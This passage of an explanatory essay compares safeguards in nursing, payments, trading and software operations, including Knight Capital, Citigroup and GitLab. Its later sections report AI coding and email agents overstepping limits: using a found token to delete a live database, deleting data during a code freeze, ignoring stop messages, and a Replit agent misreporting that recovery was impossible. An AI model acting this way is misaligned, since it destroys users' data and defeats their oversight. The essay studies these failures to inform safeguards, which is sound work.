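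Some later papers draw a stronger conclusion from this. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective, but a lack of good evidence doesn't establish that. *Tackling medication errors* calls the overall effect uncertain and notes one study that linked double-checking to fewer errors. The most reasonable reading is that a second nurse probably helps a little on average, and that this average combines good checks with very poor ones.

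*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another systematic review, explains how a check can be poor. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right medicine and dose separately, then compares results. In a "primed" check, the first nurse has already supplied the answer, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying it contains five milligrams. The chart has two signatures in either case, so it doesn't show which kind of check took place. Nurses also skip checks when they are busy, when no colleague is free, or when they see little risk.

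The hospital studies suggest that requiring a second person protects against mistakes much less than it would if the two checks were independent. They do not prove that Citibank's problem is common, because few of them measured whether the two nurses made the same mistake for the same reason.

### When an agent uses one person's credentials

Suppose an accounts clerk at an engineering firm lets an AI agent pay suppliers through her own login. The agent receives an invoice for £48,000 of machine parts, finds a matching order and pays the invoice. When the clerk handled invoices herself, she asked the workshop manager whether the goods had arrived. This time he would have told her that he had sent half of them back. The firm never listed these conversations among its financial controls, so nobody notices that they have stopped. Small firms may rely on such conversations more than on formal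 approvals.

The bank can't make up for the loss. It sees a valid login and a supplier the firm has paid before, much as the New York Fed saw authenticated orders from Bangladesh Bank. Giving the agent its own login would at least let the firm and the bank set lower limits for it and find its payments afterwards, and would make it harder for the agent to act as two people. If the clerk and her manager both let the same agent use their logins, one piece of software can satisfy a rule that requires two approvals. Amazon's Kiro agent got past a two-person rule in a related way, by inheriting an engineer's elevated access.

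A firm can instead make the agent wait until the manager approves each large payment. How much this helps depends on what the manager sees. If the agent reports in its request that the parts arrived, the order matches and £48,000 is due, he can confirm only that this account is consistent, which makes his approval a primed check. He could catch the mistake if he had the workshop's delivery records, which the agent had not consulted.

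The second approver should also see what the payment will do, based on data from the payment system instead of the agent's description. Citibank's reviewers checked the settings, which they misunderstood. Someone who knew that about $8 million was due and saw that almost $900 million was about to leave could have stopped the payment without understanding the software. A simple program that compared the two figures could have done the same. A second AI model might have missed the error if it had learned the same wrong rule about the settings as the first.

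A reviewer cannot catch every error from the amount alone. The four payments to the Philippines were between $6 million and $30 million each, which is unremarkable at an institution that handles about $800 billion a day. To see that they were strange, a reviewer had to know how Bangladesh Bank normally behaved. A reviewer checking a supplier's invoice for altered bank details could use the account number from the last payment, or a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

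Even a well-informed reviewer needs to be able to hold a payment while checking a doubt. The Fed asked Dhaka about the four Philippine orders only after paying them, and the money kept moving while its question went unanswered. Pan Asia held the $20 million while it asked. An agent's payment should likewise stay on hold if the manager is away for the weekend. That will sometimes make an honest supplier wait until Monday, so most firms would probably reserve the rule for large sums and new recipients. Other payments would then go out without even an informal check like the workshop manager's remark.

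## Automated trading: losses within minutes

Brokers let trading programs send orders directly to exchanges years before anyone connected a language model to a payment service. These programs follow fixed rules and are far simpler than AI agents, but they also carry out mistaken instructions before anyone has a chance to look at them.

Two large sales by one American mutual fund company suggest how much the time between a decision and its effect can shrink. The first sale, of 75,000 futures contracts, took more than five hours and combined manual orders with several programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May 2010, the company sold the same number in 20 minutes, using a program that responded only to trading volume. These figures come from the official report on that day's crash, as summarized in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

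### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traces the fault step by step in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

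Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

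In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if the new code had replaced the old on every server. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

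The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router began to process orders for early trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm therefore had almost an hour and a half to find and fix the fault before the losses began.

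When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received customers' orders and kept sending small orders for each of them, because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as complete but did not pass this on to the router. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, which it would have to buy back.

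Senior staff saw the positions pile up as soon as the market opened, in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The router went on trading while technicians looked for the fault. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

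Knight's staff reacted quickly but made the harm worse, whereas in the model at the start, a person who reacts in time stops it. They had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the trading even before they understood the cause.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. At that pace, even a $100 million limit would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds if Knight had connected it to the router. The loss would have been around $7 million, assuming it was proportional to the position.

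### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In 2010, the mutual fund company sold E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., the company's program began selling at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the company's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. By 2:45:27, the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The buy orders waiting in the market were worth less than 1% of what they had been that morning.

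One second later, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. In testimony to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, Duffy (2010) described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. IFM (2011), a futures-industry education body, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute them. This gave buy orders time to build up. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

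The mutual fund company's program provides some evidence that the pause caused the recovery that followed. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterward, finishing by about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the recovery did not depend on this seller stopping. More buyers must have come in, as one would expect if the pause gave them time to do so.

The stock market had no such pause, so it provides a rough comparison. CME Group told Congress that E-mini futures and the matching shares fell together until the pause, after which the futures stopped falling but the shares continued to drop. It believed the pause had helped the recovery. However, CME Group was defending its own safeguard and urging regulators to require similar pauses in other markets (CME Group, 2010). The software also pauses trading only when a price is falling unusually fast, and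 such a price might have recovered anyway. The pause probably helped, but a single event isn't enough to determine how much.

A different kind of pause affected individual shares. At about 2:45, many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their trading paused automatically by their own systems. The firms wanted time to check whether the prices were real. This was sensible for each firm, but the exchanges stayed open and sell orders kept arriving, so some investors sold shares for a penny. Other trades were made at $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed.

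The futures pause stopped both buyers and sellers, but in the stock market many potential buyers withdrew while sellers' orders still executed at whatever prices remained. A program that stops when it detects a problem is therefore not always safe, because someone else may be relying on it to continue.

The five-second pause hardly gave people time to reconsider anything, so most of the benefit must have come from other programs, which could adjust and send new orders in that time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. People would then need to work out what the news meant for prices.

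### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citibank's reviewers in the Revlon case approved a payment without seeing its total. Less than two years later, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm went ahead with a mistaken trade even though its total was on the screen. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the error in detail. Together, the two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million.

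The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The order was therefore for 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each, a total of $444 billion across 349 stocks. The trader then checked the value in a box that multiplied the quantity by the index price. A data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader mistook this for the expected figure, although other fields displayed the correct total.

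Traders could override the soft limits in the firm's software but not the hard ones. The order set off 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard limits, in one pop-up box that displayed 18 lines at a time. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole order should have revealed the mistake, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no total, because the software lacked the market data to calculate one. The trader overrode all the soft limits with one click, without scrolling down. A second box then showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

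| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount the trader meant to sell | $58m |
| Amount entered | $444bn |
| Blocked by hard limits | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after selling had begun | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6bn |
| Sold before cancellation | $1.4bn |

The shares sold came from orders in both the suspended and the unsuspended groups, so the last row overlaps with the two above it.

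Selling began at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, the trading system had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that usually watched for such alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on them. As European share prices fell, staff on that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why, though the answer was in their own monitoring system. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email about the problem at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

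The trader had found the mistake by then. At 9:07, they checked the firm's positions for another reason and saw that it had sold far more European shares than it should have. It took several attempts to cancel the order, and the last one succeeded at 9:10:30. The firm lost $48 million.

Automatic limits blocked or suspended about 94% of the order by value. The trader's cancellation still prevented the sale of at least another $23 billion of shares. The trader had time to cancel mainly because the order had gone to a program that sells in small pieces over a whole day. The purpose of this delay was to get a good price. Like the three days that bank transfers used to take, it wasn't designed as a safeguard.

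A hard limit on the total value of an order would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the London desk got the same limit 11 days after the mistake. The hard limit would have needed a reliable figure for the total, which the soft limit did not have that morning. The software could evidently calculate one, though, since it displayed $196 billion in the second box.

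### Limits, price bands and halts

When Knight's router failed, US brokers already had to check orders before sending them to an exchange. The SEC adopted this rule in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. A broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. Both UK regulators require similar controls, and both found that Citigroup had broken their rules.

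Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its systems checked orders before they reached the router, but the router then created millions of new ones, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges. Limits need to be applied after the last program that can create erroneous orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, much less than the trading loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

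Exchanges have their own safeguards, which apply whatever the broker has done. Weeks after the 2010 crash, US regulators began pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. American exchanges later replaced this with price bands, which move with the recent price and prevent trades outside them, so nobody should be able to sell a $40 share for a penny. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band, the exchange pauses trading in it.

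A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares. In May 2010, a halt required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%. It fell 9.2%, so trading continued. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), by the US stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. Regulators lowered the first threshold to 7% and based it on the S&P 500. A fall of that size now normally stops trading for 15 minutes.

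| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order or a running total is too large | A mistaken order of normal size |
| Price band | A trade would be too far from recent prices | A mistaken order at a normal price |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% in a day | A disaster at one firm or in a few shares |

Price bands and halts protect other investors more than they protect the firm that made the mistake. In 37 of the 154 stocks Knight traded, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. In many of the others, the price may never have looked unusual, but Knight still had to get rid of unwanted shares.

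### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics of halts point to what economists call the magnet effect. If investors know that trading will stop after a 7% fall, those who are nervous at 5% may sell at once for fear of getting stuck, and their selling may cause the halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that the opposite is also possible, because sellers might hold back to avoid setting off a halt that would trap them too.

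China's experience in January 2016 supports the critics. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Because the thresholds were so close, anyone who had not sold before the first halt had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed. But Chinese shares had also fallen sharply several times in 2015, so it is hard to tell how much of the selling the rule caused.

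The American threshold of 7% was largely untested until March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus set off four halts in ten days. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6% on the day of the first halt and 9.5% on the day of the second, both times lower than when trading stopped. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) suggested that the halts may have slowed the slide but had not produced a recovery. A source at a European exchange told the magazine that halts in single shares had worked well, but that market-wide halts could add to the uncertainty.

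Studies of detailed trading records are more favourable to trading halts. WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, studied the four halts and found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also tended to hold back just before a halt, the reverse of a magnet effect. Exchanges operate these halts and have an interest in defending them, but independent research on Europe supports a similar conclusion. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large trading venues and found that trading gradually slowed as the trigger came closer.

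*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results for March 2020. Immediately after each halt, prices swung more widely and the gap between buying and selling prices grew, so trading became riskier and more expensive. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market.

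None of these studies can show what would have happened without the halt. A market-wide halt stops trading in every American share at once, so researchers have no similar shares still trading to use as a comparison. It also comes after a steep fall, when the market might have calmed somewhat anyway. The case against a magnet effect is stronger, at least for short halts, because researchers can see how people trade as the threshold approaches. Being unable to trade for a few minutes does most investors little harm. A rule that may close the market until the next day gives them much more reason to rush to trade before it does, which may be why China's experience was so different.

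### When a limit can replace a person

Software could have stopped Knight's and Citigroup's losses without identifying the mistakes behind them. A program can flag a broker's $6 billion of unexplained positions as too large without finding their cause. But someone must decide in advance what to measure and where to set the limit, and the program must receive the measurement in time to act on it.

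A limit on the size of each order does not limit the total. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so such a limit would have let all of them through. At Citigroup, 291 orders worth a total of $196 billion got through a hard limit of $2 billion per order. An AI agent that pays bills could make hundreds of small mistaken payments without breaking a limit on any single payment, so it also needs a limit on the total it can spend in a day.

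The right level can change too. Citigroup used to suspend an order if the share's price had moved 5% since the trader placed it. When markets became volatile in March 2020, the firm raised the threshold to 15% to avoid repeatedly interrupting normal trades. It did not review the threshold again until after the 2022 mistake. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders.

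A limit would work in some of the earlier examples. The shop owner whose agent keeps reordering a product nobody buys could tell it not to order more while 50 remain in stock. A limit is harder to apply to the invoice for £48,000 of machine parts, because a program could have caught that mistake only if the workshop had recorded the returned parts.

Numerical limits cannot prevent other harms. No number distinguishes the notice an angry tenant sends his landlord from one he has thought about for a month. A cap of one blog post a day would not have protected Scott Shambaugh, since the agent needed only one post to attack him. In such cases, a person or an automated reviewer that can interpret text has to consider what the action means.

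Even when a limit works, a person may have to decide what happens next. Citigroup's system automatically suspended 242 orders, which the desk covering for the absent team could have released. The desk's staff were still trying to find out why the market had fallen, but their delay did no further harm through those orders, because the shares would stay unsold until someone released them.

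## Deleted data: AI coding agents compared with human operators

Deleted data may already be gone, unlike Citigroup's suspended orders, which could wait. The data's owner then needs another copy, and in several accidents people did not know whether they had one until they looked.

Coding agents write software and run commands, on a developer's computer and on the servers that hold a company's records. One short command can erase all of those records. Human engineers were deleting records by mistake long before agents existed, so the two can be compared fairly directly.

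### PocketOS, April 2026

The nine-second deletion that Wang and colleagues recorded happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Nearly all the details come from two interested parties. Crane, the company's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* when angry customers and lawyers were already involved. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database and had a product to defend. The two accounts agree on the main steps.

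The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent tried to fix a mismatched login credential by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database.

To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands directly to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request with the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway's system carried out the request at once, without requiring confirmation.

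Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so Crane lost access to those too. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

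On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site in case of fire or hardware failure.

| Point | Crane's post of 25 April | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the deletion | Friday 24 April | Some reports give 25 April |
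| Where the agent was working | Staging | Live infrastructure, according to TechSpot |
| Limits on tokens | Every token can do everything | Railway offered narrower tokens |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Offsite copies survived, according to Railway |
| Data lost for good | Three months' worth, as far as Crane then knew | None, according to Railway; "significant data loss", according to the OECD |

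TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* and Crane may both be partly right about where the agent was working, because the task was in staging but the agent's token gave it access to the live system. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is probably out of date on the final loss. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway now consider the data restored.

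The dispute about tokens is harder to settle. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace, project or environment, and admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. But PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, and none of these did that. If the addresses belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to the live environment could presumably have deleted the live database.

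Railway's staff knew about the missing safeguard before the accident. On 13 April, another customer lost a volume to the same command, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period in Railway's documentation covered only deletions through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. It is unclear why the employee called the loss permanent if Railway had offsite copies of everyone's data. Crane's post had 6.8 million views within a week, and the publicity may have helped PocketOS get a better answer than the earlier customer did.

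Railway soon extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through its API (Railway, 2026, *Changelog #0288*). It also began to delay deleting the backups and promised to make the token options clearer. The 48-hour period does not cover volumes that a user has wiped, as one user learned after replacing a volume by mistake and asking for help (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*).

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but a language model can give a convincing explanation of an action even if the explanation doesn't describe the cause. The reply also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless someone requested them. Such a rule is part of the text the model reads, so it makes a deletion less likely but not impossible. The token's permissions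 set the limit on what the agent could do.

### Replit, a mirror folder and a television series

Nine months earlier, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build applications by describing them. The agent deleted data from his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told him he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version.

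The agent was wrong. Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work" in posts reproduced by LatestLY, while Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin is not the only source for it. Masad also said Replit had backups that users could restore with one click, according to NDTV, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

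The false message could have done more damage than the deletion. Someone who builds software by talking to an agent may have no other source of advice on how to repair it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started over and let the backups expire.

The most dramatic figures come from a single developer's account in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of a project where the agent could test repairs without changing the original. Ten earlier repair tasks had gone well, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026).

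For the eleventh, the agent wrote a script to clear out the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to a different place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there too. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project, according to the developer's count from the script's log, which Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

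The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The deleted files included the local history that the developer could have used to restore the project, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

A Swedish case from October 2026 is a reason for caution about reports that an AI agent deleted data. The broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of a whole season of *The Challenge* and concluded that a person had deleted it by mistake and that a backup had failed, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 had at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, had relayed a claim from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the season,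 fully edited and a month from broadcast. The raw footage survived, but editors have to recut the season, and it will not air until 2027.

Neither TV4 nor Aftonbladet's sources have published evidence for their accounts. But a named executive's account after an investigation deserves more weight than an anonymous claim, and TV4 gained little by blaming a person and a broken backup instead of software. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentioned TV4's finding in the article but kept the agent in the headline, so a count of AI accidents based on headlines would include this one.

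### An agent that would not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, noticed that her agent was deleting her emails without permission. She had connected OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It had sorted a small test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

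In Yue's real inbox, the OpenClaw agent began deleting messages without asking. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue thinks the larger volume of email triggered compaction, in which an agent replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. The summary may have left out her instruction to ask first, but she had no direct way to check this.

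Yue was watching the conversation on her phone and sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she describes running to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

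Yue's chat messages were requests, which could stop the agent only if it read them in time and followed them. The stop that worked was on a computer in another part of the building, so her reaction time included the run to reach it, and she would have had no working stop if she had been on a train. In the earlier model, she would still count as well protected, because she was watching and reacted while there were still messages to save.

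The lasting harm may have been small. At least one of the commands in Yue's screenshots moved messages to the trash, so she could probably have restored those. All the details come from her, though the screenshots show the commands and her replies.

### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab runs an online service on which programmers store and share code. On the evening of 31 January 2017, spam and a mistaken attempt to delete an employee's account overloaded its database. A secondary server, which continuously copied the primary one, fell so far behind that the copying stopped. Engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything across again, but the copying program appeared to hang. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but GitLab had not included this in its instructions.

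At about 11:30 p.m., an engineer who had meant to finish work earlier guessed that leftover files were causing the problem and deleted the database directory. The engineer thought the command was running on the secondary, but it was running on the primary.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) states that the engineer stopped the deletion "a second or two after noticing" the mistake. In its first notice, GitLab (2017) instead wrote that the engineer took a second or two to notice it. Neither document gives the total time from the command to the stop. The engineer reacted about as fast as anyone could hope, yet only 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB (1.5%) was left.

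GitLab then looked for a copy to restore.

| Copy | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Secondary server | Engineers had already emptied it |
| Daily backup files | Missing, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database |
| Cloud provider's disk snapshots | GitLab had not switched them on for its database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
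| Extra snapshot for the test system | Usable and about six hours old |

The backup program had been failing every time it ran. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. No one at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody found out until the company needed one.

By luck, an engineer had taken the extra snapshot that afternoon to test an unrelated change. Without it, GitLab would have lost nearly a day's data instead of about six hours' worth. Copying the snapshot back took around 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab estimates that it permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the code was on other servers and survived.

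The careful engineer at GitLab, who stopped within seconds, caused more permanent loss than the agent at PocketOS, which deleted everything and had no way to undo it. This was because Railway had a recent backup that its customer, PocketOS, did not know about, while GitLab wrongly believed it had several good ones.

### If a person had pasted the command

Suppose a developer at PocketOS had asked a chatbot about the mismatched credential, and the chatbot had suggested deleting the volume. The developer might have done so through Railway's dashboard, which would have asked for confirmation and then allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion. Crane noticed the actual loss within ten minutes, too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. If the volume had been deleted through the dashboard, there would still have been nearly 48 hours to restore it.

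The developer could also have pasted the chatbot's command into a terminal. They would first have needed the volume's ID and a token with enough access. Looking for these would have given them a few more minutes to think, and they might have seen that the volume belonged to the live database. Once they pressed Enter, Railway would have deleted the volume as quickly as it did for the agent.

So a person would have had a longer window either way, but most of the difference comes from the choice of interface. People often use the dashboard because it is easier, whereas agents tend to use the API, as Abdelwahab notes. Railway had put its delay in the dashboard, so the agent bypassed it by using the API, without having to break any rule in Railway's software.

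A few minutes at the keyboard can prevent a mistake only if the operator might learn something in that time. GitLab's engineer typed the command personally and presumably read it. The command was correct for the server the engineer had in mind, so rereading it would not have shown that the engineer was on a different one. Similarly, Citibank's second and third reviewers could not spot a mistake they shared with the first. GitLab later planned to make its terminals show more clearly which server an engineer was using.

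The deleted mirror makes an even weaker case for having a person run the script. If the developer had asked a chatbot for a script to clear the folder, they could easily have received the same one. Its purpose matched the request, and few people would have noticed how it handled Windows junctions. It would have run at the same speed, about 540 files a second. If it deleted files at an even pace, someone who stopped it after 15 seconds would have saved about 85% of them, but only someone who expected trouble would have been watching the live project.

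The other accidents look different because the agent did something its user had not asked for. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so he is very unlikely to have run a chatbot's command to change the live database. Yue would have had to delete her messages batch by batch, and would surely have stopped at a command that emptied most of the inbox. A person who carries out each step can refuse a bad one, though this protects them less if they have got used to pasting whatever the chatbot gives them. There seem to be no good figures on how common that habit is.

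### Speed, permissions, delays and backups

Four weaknesses recur in these cases, and one way to separate them is to ask how much fixing each one alone would have helped.

| Case | Slower deletion | Narrower permissions | A delay or undo | A usable backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Only if it took many minutes | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented the outage or made it brief | Would have shortened the outage |
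| Mirror folder | If the developer was watching | Would have protected the live files | Would have saved the files | Would have saved most of the work |
| Yue's inbox | Yes, since she was watching | Would have prevented it | Probably available through the trash | Less important if the trash worked |
| GitLab | Yes, since the engineer noticed quickly | Little, since the engineer needed both servers | Would have saved the data | Would have saved most of the data |

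How fast a deletion runs depends mainly on the computer and hardly at all on who starts it. GitLab's engineer erased a database in what may have been seconds, while the agent's script took nearly two minutes to clear the mirror. Agents are faster at the steps before the deletion, such as finding the token and writing the command. They also take more actions in a day, which can matter more than the seconds they save on each one.

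AI agents can make fewer mistakes per command than human engineers and still cause more disasters, because they run more commands. Suppose a company's engineers run 20 risky commands a month and get one in 10,000 disastrously wrong, which works out to one disaster about every 42 years. The company then brings in agents that run 2,000 such commands a month and get only one in 50,000 disastrously wrong. It would now expect a disaster about every two years. Nobody has published the real error rates for either group, and they can't be calculated from accident reports, which leave out the commands that went well.

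People may also give an agent more access too soon because of its good record. Ten successful repairs came before the one that destroyed the developer's project. If the tasks were alike and independent, ten straight successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The eleventh task also differed from the others in the feature that mattered, the junctions. Yue's test inbox had the same limitation, because it was too small to trigger the problem she later suspected.

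Companies granted excessive permissions long before AI agents existed, and intruders have always searched forgotten files for passwords. Now a legitimate tool may search them too while trying to be helpful. An employee could have had access to PocketOS's token for years without thinking of using it to delete a disk. The agent searched for a credential, found one and used it for a purpose its owner had never intended. Any permission an agent can reach is therefore a risk, even if no human colleague would use it.

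Interfaces with no delay also predate agents. Abdelwahab explains that Railway built its API for scripts that release new software automatically and need their commands to run at once. An engineer usually writes and tests such a script before relying on it, and it then does much the same thing every time. An agent writes a new command for each situation, so nobody has tested it. The API was reasonably safe for scripts but much less safe once agents started using it.

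Missing backups are the factor least specific to agents. They caused much of the damage at GitLab and apparently at TV4, and in the mirror case the developer had no current copy anywhere else. A more careful agent would not have protected any of these owners from a disk failure.

Railway puts more of the blame on agents. Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between a test system and a live one, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. The GitLab engineer did stop and ask for help, and Yue's agent did carry on. But the engineer also confused two servers with different names, and the agent that cleared the mirror reported its mistake without being asked. Railway also has an interest in blaming agents, since a person could have lost a database through the same API call.

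After its own accident, GitLab decided to focus on recovery instead of stopping engineers from running certain commands. It reasoned that blocking one dangerous command would not protect against a corrupted disk or the many other ways to lose data. That still holds for companies that use agents, but they also need backups that can't be deleted with any credential an agent might find, because PocketOS's agent found a token that nobody had given it.

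## Approval prompts: asking a person before the agent acts

An *approval prompt* can prevent a deletion that a backup would otherwise have to repair. The agent proposes an action, and its software holds the action until a person allows or refuses it. Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file.

An approval prompt creates a delay between an agent's decision to act directly and the effect of that action. In the earlier model, someone had to react before the delay ended, but here the agent waits for the person's answer and does nothing if none comes. Protection depends on which actions trigger a prompt and on whether the person recognises a harmful proposal.

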